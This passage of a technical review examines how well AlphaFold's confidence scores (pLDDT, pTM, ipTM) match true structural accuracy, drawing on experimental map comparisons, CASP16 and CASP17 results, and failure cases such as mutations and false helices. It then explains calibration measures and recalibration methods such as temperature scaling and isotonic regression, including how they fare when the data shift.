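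The score for whole chains, pTM, did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.85 with the true TM-score on the 10,795 chains. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues also tested it on 151 chains with more than 800 resolved residues and no good template, where errors in the arrangement of domains are most likely, and found a correlation of 0.84. On the fitted line, a pTM of 0.8 corresponded to a true TM-score of about 0.85, so pTM was slightly too low in that range.

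### Confidence across the human proteome

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues predicted structures for 98.5% of human proteins. Of all residues in human proteins, 58.0% had a pLDDT above 70, including 35.7% above 90. The other 42% scored 70 or less or belonged to proteins the team had left out, mostly because they were longer than 2,700 residues. Experimentally determined structures had covered 17% of all residues.

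Much of that 42% may be disordered, meaning it has no fixed shape to predict, so the figure is not an error rate. An earlier study had estimated that 37% to 50% of human residues are disordered. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested whether low pLDDT identifies such residues on a standard benchmark of 178,124 residues. If one picks a disordered and an ordered residue at random, the disordered one has the lower pLDDT about 90% of the time. That made pLDDT competitive with the best dedicated disorder predictor, although nobody had trained it to predict disorder.

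Bacterial proteins have much less disorder and score much higher. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of 73% for the share of residues scoring above 90 in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, about twice the human share.

### Checking predictions against experimental maps

Terwilliger and colleagues made the most detailed independent check of the high scores. An X-ray experiment yields a map of electron density. A crystallographer builds a model of the protein to fit the map and deposits it in the Protein Data Bank. If AlphaFold 2 disagrees with the deposited model, either one could be wrong, as in the case of the NMR protein T1029, so Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions directly with the maps.

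Researchers took all 215 suitable structures that crystallographers had solved over six months in 2021 and 2022 by a method typical of relatively difficult cases. They recalculated the maps from the raw data without using the deposited models, and kept the 102 best maps. The procedure started from AlphaFold 2's predictions, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold. The deposited models still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions, so where the two disagreed, the deposited model was generally more credible.

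That justified using the deposited models as the standard. Terwilliger and colleagues laid each prediction over its deposited model and measured the distance between the two positions of each alpha carbon. For comparison, they did the same with 926 pairs of crystal structures, each pair showing the same protein in two different kinds of crystal.

| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
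|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystals | – | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score ranks residues well, since both columns of errors get steadily worse from the top band to the bottom. But the top band is so large that it holds most of the errors. Of every 1,000 residues in this sample, about 130 were off by more than 2 Å, and about 86 of those had a pLDDT above 90. Flagging every residue below 90 would have marked 140 residues and found only about 44 of the 130.

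The proportions would differ for the human proteome, where low scores are far more common. Each of the two lowest bands contains only 2% of the residues, so the 33% and 77% are less certain than the figures above them.

Not all of the 10% counts against pLDDT. Some of it is natural variation, because 5% of atoms differ by more than 2 Å even between two crystals of the same protein. More of it comes from how the errors were measured. A small bend in the middle of a protein can shift everything beyond it by several ångströms but barely lower its lDDT. For atoms 4 to 8 Å apart, the predicted distance typically differed from the measured one by 0.1 Å, no more than between two crystals. For atoms about 50 Å apart, the difference was 0.7 Å, compared with 0.4 Å between crystals.

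Terwilliger and colleagues removed these gradual distortions by smoothly warping each prediction towards the deposited model. The median difference over a whole chain fell from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å, the same as for pairs of crystals after similar treatment. Much of the typical excess error is therefore long-range, which PAE estimates and pLDDT does not. Some predictions also had local errors. In one coral enzyme (database code 7S5L), the backbone of residues 137 to 142 did not fit the electron density, although every residue shown had a pLDDT above 90.

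Warped predictions also matched the maps less well than the deposited models did, with their average correlation rising only from 0.56 to 0.67. One reason is the side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and largely determine its chemical properties. To examine them separately, the team grafted AlphaFold 2's side chains onto the deposited backbones. They left out residues with a pLDDT below 70 and those touching a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. Of the remaining side chains, 20% were in a clearly different position from those in the deposited model, and 7% were incompatible with the map. The true error rate should lie between those figures. The corresponding figures for the pairs of crystals were 6% and 2%.

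AlphaFold 2 did no better on the important residues, even though evolution conserves them and AlphaFold 2 learns from evolution. The publications on these structures discussed 733 residues by name, and 53 of them, again 7%, were incompatible with the map.

Terwilliger and colleagues rightly consider their results consistent with DeepMind's. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues had reported that the first angle of the side chain is right for 80% of residues above a pLDDT of 90. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis. An error of 1 Å hardly matters for recognizing a distant relative of a protein, but it may matter a great deal for fitting a drug into a pocket. Curry's demand for 0.3 Å accuracy in drug work looks severe, since the table shows that 0.3 Å is the median difference between two crystals of the same protein. Terwilliger and colleagues advise treating even very confident predictions as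 hypotheses and checking the details by experiment.

### Proteins with several shapes

Confident errors have several causes, and a better confidence score would help with only some of them. One cause is that many proteins change shape as they work, while AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one structure.

The CASP14 target T1024 was a transporter called LmrP, which carries molecules across a membrane by opening to one side and then the other. AlphaFold 2's first five predictions were almost identical, all open to the inside. Jumper and colleagues were suspicious because they knew how such transporters behave, and because AlphaFold 2's separate prediction of distances included contacts between the two domains that the predicted structures lacked. They tried to get the other shape by giving AlphaFold 2 known structures of related proteins in that shape, but this made little difference while the input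 also contained 5,702 related sequences. The second shape appeared only when they cut the number of sequences to 30.

They submitted both shapes. The measured structure was open to the outside. The third of their five submissions fitted it best, with a TM-score of 0.929, compared with 0.682 for the best of the original five. A large molecule in the pore had held the transporter in that position, and nobody had told the contestants about it. A later study, which Jumper and colleagues cite, combined AlphaFold 2 with separate distance measurements and suggested that the inward-facing prediction was also correct, but for a state that no experiment had yet captured.

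pLDDT could not have caught this. Both domains were accurate in either arrangement, and the sequence does not determine which arrangement an experimenter will find. There was a hint in the low scores of the linker between the domains, which suggested that it might bend. But the reason for doubt came mostly from knowledge of the protein family. The same limit applies to pTM. In the test on long chains, the prediction whose pTM was most over-optimistic (code 6OFS) looked to Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues like a plausible alternative shape of the protein and not a mistake.

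### Missing partners

Standard AlphaFold 2 takes a single chain as input, without the other proteins, drugs, metals or DNA that the chain may touch in reality. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found, on 3,007 recent chains without good templates, that accuracy is much lower when many of a chain's contacts are with different chains.

The score can often catch these errors. In one such chain (7KPX, chain C), AlphaFold 2 predicted the compact domain well but mispredicted the long stretch that lies against the other proteins, and that stretch had low pLDDT. This makes sense because the Protein Data Bank has many chains taken from complexes, so training included many failures of this kind and the network could learn to recognize them. The score can't be used to identify the cause, however, because a stretch that folds only against its partner gets the same low score as one that never folds.

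Other cases are harder. AlphaFold 2's prediction of T1047s1, a CASP14 chain from an assembly of 78 identical copies, got a GDT_TS of only 50.5. It included the chain's very long sheet but set it at the wrong angle and curled it, probably because nothing else in the single chain touches the sheet. Terwilliger and colleagues mention a protein (code 7E1D) whose two copies swap domains, but AlphaFold 2 predicted it as one compact chain. The arrangement is wrong, but the surroundings of most residues may be close to right, so the error would lower lDDT only slightly.

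One remedy is to include the partners in the prediction, as AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3 allow, but the system then has to place them correctly, and pLDDT is not much help in judging whether it has. *CONFIDE* examined Boltz-1 predictions of complexes held together by molecular glues, small molecules that make two proteins stick to each other when they otherwise would not. Boltz-1 is built on the same lines as AlphaFold 3. The rank correlation between pLDDT and the actual error was only 0.42 in magnitude.

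The same work combined pLDDT with a second measure, based on how the network's internal representation changes as it removes noise from the structure, and raised the correlation to 0.73. Some of the poor predictions placed atoms less than 1.5 Å apart when they should have been farther apart, and the second measure tended to pick these out. The network's activations evidently contained signs of error that pLDDT did not capture, so at least some of these errors could be detected. The comparison is a little unfair to the AlphaFold family, though, because the score meant for the placement of chains is ipTM, not pLDDT.

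### Mutations

A single changed amino acid can cause a disease, so biologists want to know how a given mutation affects a protein's structure. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on 6,967 pairs of crystal structures, each pair showing a normal protein and a version of it with one mutation.

The main difficulty is that even structures of the same normal protein differ slightly. Liu and colleagues therefore used only normal proteins with at least five crystal structures, and measured how much the distances around each residue vary among them. If the distances around a residue vary by 0.2 Å on average, and the mutant differs from the normal structures by 0.4 Å there, the mutant's difference is twice the natural variation. If the standard deviation of that variation is 0.04 Å, the mutant's difference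 is (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.04 = 5 standard deviations above the average.

The correlation between AlphaFold 3's predicted differences and the measured differences at the site of the mutation was about 0.75. But the natural variation among the normal structures, which contains no information about the mutation, predicted the measured differences about equally well, because some parts of a protein are looser than others and differ more in any comparison. After Liu and colleagues divided out this effect, the correlation fell to about 0.55, and for mutations with changes above five standard deviations it was about 0.2. In a potassium channel where the mutation clearly disturbed the structure, AlphaFold 3's prediction for the mutant stayed close to the normal form.

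When Liu and colleagues kept only predictions with a pLDDT of at least 90, the correlation for the disruptive mutations did not improve. The results were even worse for mutants whose exact sequence was absent from the training data, and Boltz-2 had the same weakness. This suggests that the systems tend to predict the familiar structure of the normal protein, which is nearly right for most mutations because most change the structure little.

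pLDDT probably could not have caught these errors even if it were perfect. On average, the mutations only doubled the natural variation at the site, and a shift of a few tenths of an ångström barely lowers lDDT, whose strictest test allows 0.5 Å. A prediction can therefore deserve its score of 95 and still miss the one change that the user asked about. Someone who wants to know the effect of a mutation needs a score for the difference between two structures, and pLDDT estimates the accuracy of one.

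The same problem appears with mutations in a binding site. *CONFIDE* examined mutations in the protein BTK that make it resistant to the drug fenebrutinib. The measured change in binding had a correlation of 0.03 with pLDDT and 0.83 with the combined score. pLDDT was not designed to measure how tightly a drug binds, so the low correlation is not a calibration failure. Still, a high pLDDT on a mutated pocket does not reliably show that the drug still fits.

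Larger changes to the sequence can mislead too. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) cites an adversarial test in which researchers looked for sequences that would disrupt AlphaFold 2's predictions. Changing five residues was enough to produce a drastically different predicted structure, often with confidence similar to the original's. A better score could have helped here, because such small changes rarely alter a protein's real fold, so at least one of the two confident predictions was likely to be wrong.

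### Implausible helices

A helix, the most common regular structure in proteins, is a coil with between three and four residues per turn. AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts helices of 100 to 300 residues that run through empty space, often with sharp bends, and it frequently gives them a pLDDT above 70. Sarti and Cazals searched the whole human proteome for such predictions.

Their method first counts how many other residues lie within 10 Å of each residue. This count is high inside a compact protein and low in a lone helix. They then compare the pattern of counts around each residue with those in a collection of 100,000 labelled residues and find the 100 most similar. The share of those 100 that came from plausible structures is the residue's abstraqt score. A residue counts as a disagreement if its pLDDT is at least 70 but its abstraqt score is 0.3 or lower.

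Of 23,393 human predictions, 3,711 (15.8%) had such disagreements in at least a tenth of their residues, and 480 (2.1%) had them in at least half. Long, bent helices accounted for most of them. Sarti and Cazals also looked at 273 proteins with no measured structure but with experimental evidence of disorder. Among proteins with certain packing patterns, AlphaFold 2 predicted regular structure, mostly long helices, for as much as 80% of the residues that experiments had found to be disordered.

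The 15.8% measures disagreement between two scores, not an error rate. Sarti and Cazals say their labels are too imperfect for a normal accuracy test. They also used a geometric rule to pick their examples of implausible helices and strands from the human predictions, then applied the finished score to the same proteome. Some of the helices may be real under the right conditions, like the one in 4E-BP2, which forms when the protein binds its partner. The experimental evidence on disorder is stronger and shows that part of the problem is genuine.

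pLDDT is high for these helices for two reasons. In a helix, 15 Å covers about ten residues in each direction, and the regular coil fixes nearly all the distances within that range, so if the real protein has a helix there, the lDDT will be high even if the helix bends oddly further along. If the real stretch is disordered, an experiment usually resolves no atoms in it, so training has nothing to compare the prediction with and gives little direct penalty for a false helix.

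A disorder predictor that works from the sequence alone can catch some of these cases, because its predictions for them often differ from AlphaFold 2's. Sarti and Cazals found that three standard programs for checking measured structures do not help. Two of them look mainly at angles along the chain, which are normal in a false helix, and the third gives low scores to both disordered regions and false structure. In AlphaFold 3, false structure typically has very low confidence, so the confidence score should catch most of it.

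### Choosing predictions by their score

pLDDT is also weaker when people use it to choose among many predictions. Jumper and colleagues warned of this after CASP14. Changes that raised pLDDT had generally made their models more accurate, they wrote, but testing too many changes risked a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

Random error alone can inflate pLDDT when someone runs many predictions and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose every prediction of a difficult protein has a true lDDT of 70, and pLDDT differs from the true value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. A single prediction will have a pLDDT of 70 on average, but the highest of 20 will average about 79, and the highest of 1,000 about 86. That last score is near the top of the "confident" band instead of at the bottom, though the structure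 is no more accurate. In practice, the errors of repeated runs are partly shared, so the inflation from this source would be smaller. But someone who tries different settings as well as different random starts may find a setting that raises the score without improving the structure.

For the viral protein ORF8, Jumper and colleagues used an experimental version of AlphaFold 2 with four linked copies, in which training rewarded mainly the copy that did best on each example. They suspected that this might raise the confidence scores. Before relying on the scores, they checked on five other viral proteins that higher pLDDT still went with higher accuracy, even between versions of the system. This was the right check, though the sample was small. For one piece of the RNA polymerase, though, a change of method raised the pLDDT from 75.0 to 89.3 while accuracy, measured by GDT_TS, fell slightly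 from 79.2 to 78.9.

Selection works on a modest scale. For the CASP14 domains, the top-ranked of five submissions scored on average 0.69 points of GDT_TS above the mean of all five, and the best scored 1.49 above it. Jumper and colleagues write that their ranking achieved 86% of the possible improvement. They seem to have divided the 0.69 gain by the remaining 0.80 between the top-ranked submission and the best one. The gain is 46% of the full 1.49 between the mean and the best.

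The 2024 round, CASP16, tested selection on a much larger scale. For most targets, organisers supplied about 8,000 structures made with AlphaFold 2, and each group picked the five it judged best. In *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, Fadini, Studer and Read (2025) report that the best pick by any group for each target ranked, on average, 147th in the full set by TM-score and 62nd by a measure of the contacts between chains. Those ranks make the results look worse than they were, because many of the structures were nearly identical. Most groups did better than AlphaFold 2's own scores at choosing among single chains and among complexes of identical chains, but ipTM and pTM did better than most groups for complexes of different chains. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* also describes ranking as a persistent weakness of most groups.

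### Self-assessed accuracy in CASP16 and CASP17

Since 2022, pLDDT has been the standard form in which CASP groups estimate their own errors. In CASP16, Fadini and colleagues compared the pLDDT values of 54 groups with the true lDDT on 93 domains. They scored the size of the difference as well as the correlation, because users interpret the values directly.

All the best results came from the 25 groups that mostly gave a separate pLDDT for each atom, and the leading groups told the assessors they had used AlphaFold 3. An entry of only AlphaFold 3's output came second when the assessors averaged the scores over each residue. The assessors concluded that AlphaFold 3 estimates its accuracy better than AlphaFold 2 does, and that scoring each atom separately explains only part of the improvement. One group's apparent lead over plain AlphaFold 3 disappeared when the assessors removed 3 of the 93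 domains.

The better estimates help crystallographers, who can give less weight to the low-confidence parts of a predicted model when they use it to solve a new structure. On the assessors' scale of expected usefulness, AlphaFold 3's models scored 13.0 without weights, 16.3 with one weight per residue and 17.6 with one per atom.

At the contacts between chains, AlphaFold 3's pLDDT was among the best estimates of the accuracy of each residue's surroundings, as good as those of specialist programs that could compare many models. It was weaker on measures of only the fit between the chains, as expected from what it was trained to predict. Predictions were also much less accurate for complexes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as very difficult, especially antibodies bound to their antigens, and each group predicted only about a quarter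 of these difficult targets correctly.

Fadini and colleagues found little sign that groups had changed AlphaFold's confidence scores, so the 54 entries represent far fewer than 54 independent attempts at self-assessment. The assessors recommended that the next round judge only groups that do more than pass on AlphaFold's scores.

That round, CASP17, ran through the summer of 2026. Before the results came out, CASP (2026) described model builders' accuracy estimates as "consistently reliable", based on earlier rounds. It stopped asking outside programs to grade models of single proteins, and for the first time asked builders to assess their own models of DNA and RNA structures and of proteins bound to small molecules. CASP's judgement fits the developers' tests and the CASP16 results for pLDDT, but those mostly concern proteins, and prediction is still much less accurate in the new categories.

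The rankings appeared at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describe the results of a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. The team's system generates candidate structures with several prediction programs, then evaluates and selects among them. The team came first on all three sets of models in estimating accuracy for protein complexes and single nucleic acid chains, and also took first places for the structures themselves. A first place means that the team's estimates were better than its rivals', but doesn't show how far they were from the measured accuracy.

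## How can a confidence score be turned into a probability?

A biologist with a predicted complex usually wants to know the chance that the prediction is right, but ipTM estimates how similar the prediction is to the true structure. Converting an ipTM of 0.8 into a probability requires deciding what counts as right and then measuring how often past predictions with similar scores met that standard.

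### Right to what standard?

DockQ, a common measure of how well a predicted contact between proteins matches the measured one, runs from 0 to 1. Structural biologists conventionally call a model acceptable from 0.23, medium quality from 0.49 and high quality from 0.80. Suppose that of 100 complexes with an ipTM of about 0.8, 90 are at least acceptable, 75 are at least medium quality and 40 are high quality. The chance of being right is then 90%, 75% or 40%, depending on the standard, so no single score can equal all three.

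Sagadinov and colleagues therefore define a separate function for each standard:

g_t(s) = P(DockQ ≥ t | s)

This is the probability that a complex with score s reaches a DockQ of at least t. The user has to choose t. Someone who wants to know roughly which surfaces touch may need only 0.23, while someone designing a drug to fit the contact may need 0.80.

### Checking stated probabilities

Once the event is defined, anyone with enough past cases can compare stated probabilities with results. The usual method is to sort the predictions into bins by stated probability and calculate the share in each bin that was correct. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average stated probability in the bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the system is calibrated and below it if the system is overconfident.

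The table shows an invented system that made 100 predictions and used only three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of predictions | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.8 |
| All | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | – | 0.14 | 24.1 |

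The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. For the table, the ECE is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.14.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

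Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A prediction given 0.9 adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The table's total of 24.1 gives a Brier score of 0.241. Lower is better for both measures.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) explains how to separate them. Replacing the stated probabilities with the observed shares (0.70, 0.50 and 0.25) lowers the Brier score by 0.0235, to 0.2175, and this reduction measures the miscalibration. Giving every prediction the overall share of 0.55 would produce a score of 0.2475. This is 0.030 worse than 0.2175, and the difference measures the discrimination. So this system ranks its predictions usefully, but its miscalibration of 0.0235 cancels most of the 0.030 benefit.

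### What calibration error misses

ECE does not measure discrimination, so a system that gave all 100 of these predictions a confidence of 55% would get a perfect score of zero. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about any classifier that ignores its input.

ECE can give a worse score to a forecaster who knows more. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, describe events whose true chances are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. One forecaster knows and states each chance exactly. Without bins, every stated probability is unique, so the "share right" for each is a single outcome of 0 or 1, at least a third away from the stated value. The ECE is therefore at least 0.33. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets an ECE near zero. Bins reduce the problem but don't remove it, and Hartline and colleagues found it in every calibration measure then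 known. Their alternative uses two bins, averages over all positions of the boundary between them, and gives the lowest expected error to the forecaster who states the true chances.

The choice of bins also matters. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the diagrams differed drastically. With about 90 forecasts in ten bins, each bin has only about nine, so moving a boundary slightly can change a bin's result a lot. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls ECE "the most criticised metric", although it is also one of the most widely used.

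The most serious limitation of calibration for someone with a single case is that it describes groups. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) imagine a calibrated model that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Sixty per cent of them do have cancer, but half the group could have a risk of 100% and the other half a risk of 20%, so the figure would be wrong for everybody. Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to estimate a lower limit on this variation within groups and found such variation in image and language models, especially on data unlike their training data.

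### Temperature scaling

When a system's probabilities are inaccurate, its developers can often correct them without retraining it, through a process called recalibration. They take labelled cases that the system did not train on, fit a function from its scores to the observed results, and apply that function to every later score.

Much of the current interest in calibration goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017). They found that the image and text classifiers of the time were typically miscalibrated by 4 to 10 percentage points, mostly through overconfidence. They attributed this to the fact that a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training penalty by becoming more confident.

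Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, fits a single number T. For a yes-or-no prediction, it converts the stated probability to odds, divides the logarithm of the odds by T and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2, this is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. A probability of 99% becomes 91%. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest penalty on the labelled cases. On one 110-layer image classifier, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any of the classifier's answers.

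Temperature scaling suits a network that is too confident in both directions, but it would not work well for ipTM. A score of 0.5 stays at 50% for any T, because its log-odds are zero. If complexes with an ipTM of 0.5 almost never reach high quality, no value of T can correct the 50% estimate. Platt scaling fits a second number that shifts all the log-odds up or down, which solves this problem but still imposes a fixed S-shaped curve.

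### Isotonic regression on eight cases

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. Among the functions that satisfy this condition, it picks the one with the lowest Brier score on the labelled cases. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) gives the standard algorithm, which pools neighbouring results that are out of order. The example below applies it to eight invented complexes, sorted by ipTM.

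| ipTM | Reached the standard? | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.42 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.58 | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.66 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.74 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.81 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each case starts with a value of 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The success at 0.51 has a lower score but a higher value than the failure at 0.58, so step 1 pools the two cases and gives both their average, 0.5. Step 2 does the same for the success at 0.74 and the failure at 0.81. The case at 0.66 has a value of 1, which is higher than the 0.5 of the pool after it, so step 3 adds it to that pool. The pool then has two successes in three cases, an average of 0.67. The values no longer fall as the score rises,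 so the algorithm stops. A new complex with an ipTM of 0.70 would get a probability of 67%.

The top case shows the method's weakness, because it gets a probability of 100% from a single success. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested both methods on models built from many decision trees. They found that isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling with fewer than about 2,000 labelled cases, because it followed chance results too closely. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) also found that isotonic regression needed more labelled data than Platt scaling, though the numbers were much smaller. It grouped one model's decisions by type and measured how many labelled items per group each method needed to cut the calibration error by about a third. Temperature scaling needed 10, Platt scaling 20 and isotonic regression 80. Temperature scaling soon stopped improving, though,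 and Platt scaling did better from 40 items per group.

Pooling can also determine the bins of a reliability diagram, since each pooled group can serve as a bin. When Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the Niamey diagram this way for the European weather centre's ensemble, one group contained all forecasts of a 17% to 38% chance of rain, and it rained after 12.5% of them. Another contained forecasts from 40% to 81%, and it rained after 48% of them.

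### Recalibrating AlphaFold's interface scores

In October 2026 Sagadinov and colleagues applied isotonic regression to ipTM, with a separate function for each of the three DockQ standards. They used three sets of predictions:

- AlphaFold 3 models of antibodies bound to their targets. The researchers fitted the functions on 269,105 models of 7,045 complexes and tested them on 62,681 models of 1,257 later complexes.
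- AlphaFold-Multimer predictions for 1,922 complexes of two to six chains. The researchers divided the complexes into five parts and tested each part with a function fitted on the other four.
- 304 pairs of chains from the AlphaFold Database for which measured structures exist. For this test they reused the functions fitted on the general complexes, without any adjustment.

The table's ranking column gives the chance that a randomly chosen model that meets the standard scores higher than one that doesn't. Each cell shows the raw ipTM first and the recalibrated version second.

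| Test set | DockQ at least | ECE | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | 0.23 | 0.146 → 0.028 | 0.121 → 0.093 | 0.927 → 0.926 |
| Antibodies | 0.49 | 0.191 → 0.014 | 0.133 → 0.082 | 0.938 → 0.938 |
| Antibodies | 0.80 | 0.334 → 0.013 | 0.203 → 0.072 | 0.932 → 0.933 |
| General complexes | 0.23 | 0.077 → 0.020 | 0.138 → 0.131 | 0.891 → 0.884 |
| General complexes | 0.49 | 0.196 → 0.009 | 0.173 → 0.119 | 0.913 → 0.907 |
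| General complexes | 0.80 | 0.443 → 0.012 | 0.322 → 0.106 | 0.876 → 0.869 |
| Database pairs | 0.23 | 0.102 → 0.116 | 0.142 → 0.156 | 0.886 → 0.884 |
| Database pairs | 0.49 | 0.092 → 0.163 | 0.146 → 0.187 | 0.879 → 0.878 |
| Database pairs | 0.80 | 0.309 → 0.081 | 0.212 → 0.112 | 0.865 → 0.857 |

Recalibration worked very well within each of the first two sets. The clearest case is high quality for antibodies, where the ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.01 and the ranking hardly changed. If the raw scores are consistently too high, adding up the ipTMs of 1,000 such models as though they were probabilities would overestimate the number of high-quality models by about 330. With the recalibrated values, the total would be off by at most about 13. Sagadinov and colleagues also checked this kind of sum for the models with the highest ipTMs, which are the ones a laboratory would test, and the recalibrated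 estimates stayed close to the observed success rates.

The small changes in ranking come mainly from ties. Pooling gives several complexes the same probability, as with the three at 0.67 above, so their order is lost.

Even a score designed to predict DockQ itself needs a separate function for each standard. One such score, pDockQ2, combines the pLDDT and PAE values at the contact. On the antibodies, its ECE was 0.19 for acceptable quality and 0.03 for high quality. After the researchers refitted it to antibody data, the ECE fell to 0.10 for acceptable quality but rose to 0.13 for high quality. pDockQ2 ranked the antibody models slightly better than ipTM at the two lower standards, even though it did not give the best probabilities. Recalibrating it separately for each standard should give both good rankings and good probabilities.

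### When the cases change

On the pairs from the AlphaFold Database, the transferred functions did worse than raw ipTM for acceptable and medium quality, and better only for high quality. The scores still ranked models almost as well as on the general complexes, but the chance of success at a given score had changed. A likely reason is that about 40% of the general complexes have three or more chains, whereas the new set has only pairs, and that the general set leaves out close relatives of AlphaFold-Multimer's training data.

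Sagadinov and colleagues then fitted new functions on between 5 and 90 of the 304 pairs and tested them on the rest. For high quality, where raw ipTM had the largest error, even the smallest sets improved on it greatly. For the two lower standards, about 30 pairs were enough to beat the raw score on ECE, while the Brier score improved more slowly. The researchers repeated each test on 100 stratified samples. Stratifying makes a small sample resemble the whole set more than an ordinary random draw would, so a user with 30 pairs may get worse results. On the antibodies, 50 labelled models improved both measures at every standard, and the benefit levelled off at 500 to 1,000 models.

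In language models, too, a correction fitted on one kind of task can make probabilities less accurate on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied models that grade answers and state a probability that each one is correct. They fitted corrections on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarizing, in 448 combinations of model and tasks. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse than no correction in 34% of the combinations. When it was fitted instead on 16 labelled answers from the new task, it made the score worse in 12%, and temperature scaling fitted on the same 16 answers did so in 9%. These rates are approximate because each test used only 24 answers.

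How well recalibration works for image classifiers depends on how much the new images differ from the old ones. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers on new subtypes of familiar categories. On one dataset, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.4 percentage points for the subtypes seen in training, but only from 21.7 to 17.8 for the new ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted on clear satellite images left one model's calibration error on cloudy images practically unchanged, at 0.40. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), recalibrated image models can be worse calibrated than the original models when the images change severely.

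In medicine, a model's probabilities can become inaccurate just because the condition is more or less common in a new group of patients. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model for coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease. The aneurysms affected 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city's group and 9.7% in another's. If nothing else differed, every patient's odds would be about 4.4 times higher in the second city, so a 10% risk in the first would correspond to a 33% risk there. The researchers corrected their model by shifting all patients' odds by a single factor. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model whose ranking score stayed near 0.90 at a new site, but only 61 cases occurred there for every 100 it predicted.

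### Why the local cases need labels

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee good calibration if it adjusts a function from the new scores alone, without finding out which predictions were right. Suppose all the new cases look identical, and the true chance of success is either 25% or 75%. The unlabelled data are the same in both situations, so any method must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them. Methods that use unlabelled data therefore have to assume something about what has changed and what hasn't. In the Kawasaki example, the assumption would be that only the rate of aneurysms differs.

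The number of labelled cases needed depends on the purpose. Thirty pairs of proteins were enough to reduce an average error, but hospitals that use a risk estimate to plan a patient's care may need many more cases. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, examined a score for unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, used at a large hospital in Tennessee and two smaller ones. A recalibration fitted at the large hospital worked less well at the smaller ones. Under published guidelines, the smaller hospitals needed 16,461 and 15,299 cases of their own to recalibrate the score, but had only 3,187 and 905.

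Fitting the function on the smaller hospitals' own cases brought their calibration closer to ideal but made it more variable. Pooling all three hospitals' data did not help, because the large hospital supplied at least 88% of the cases and the pooled function was close to the one fitted on that hospital alone. Repeating the smaller hospitals' cases until the total met the guideline worked for one of them but not for the one with 905 cases, probably because the function fitted the repeated cases too closely.

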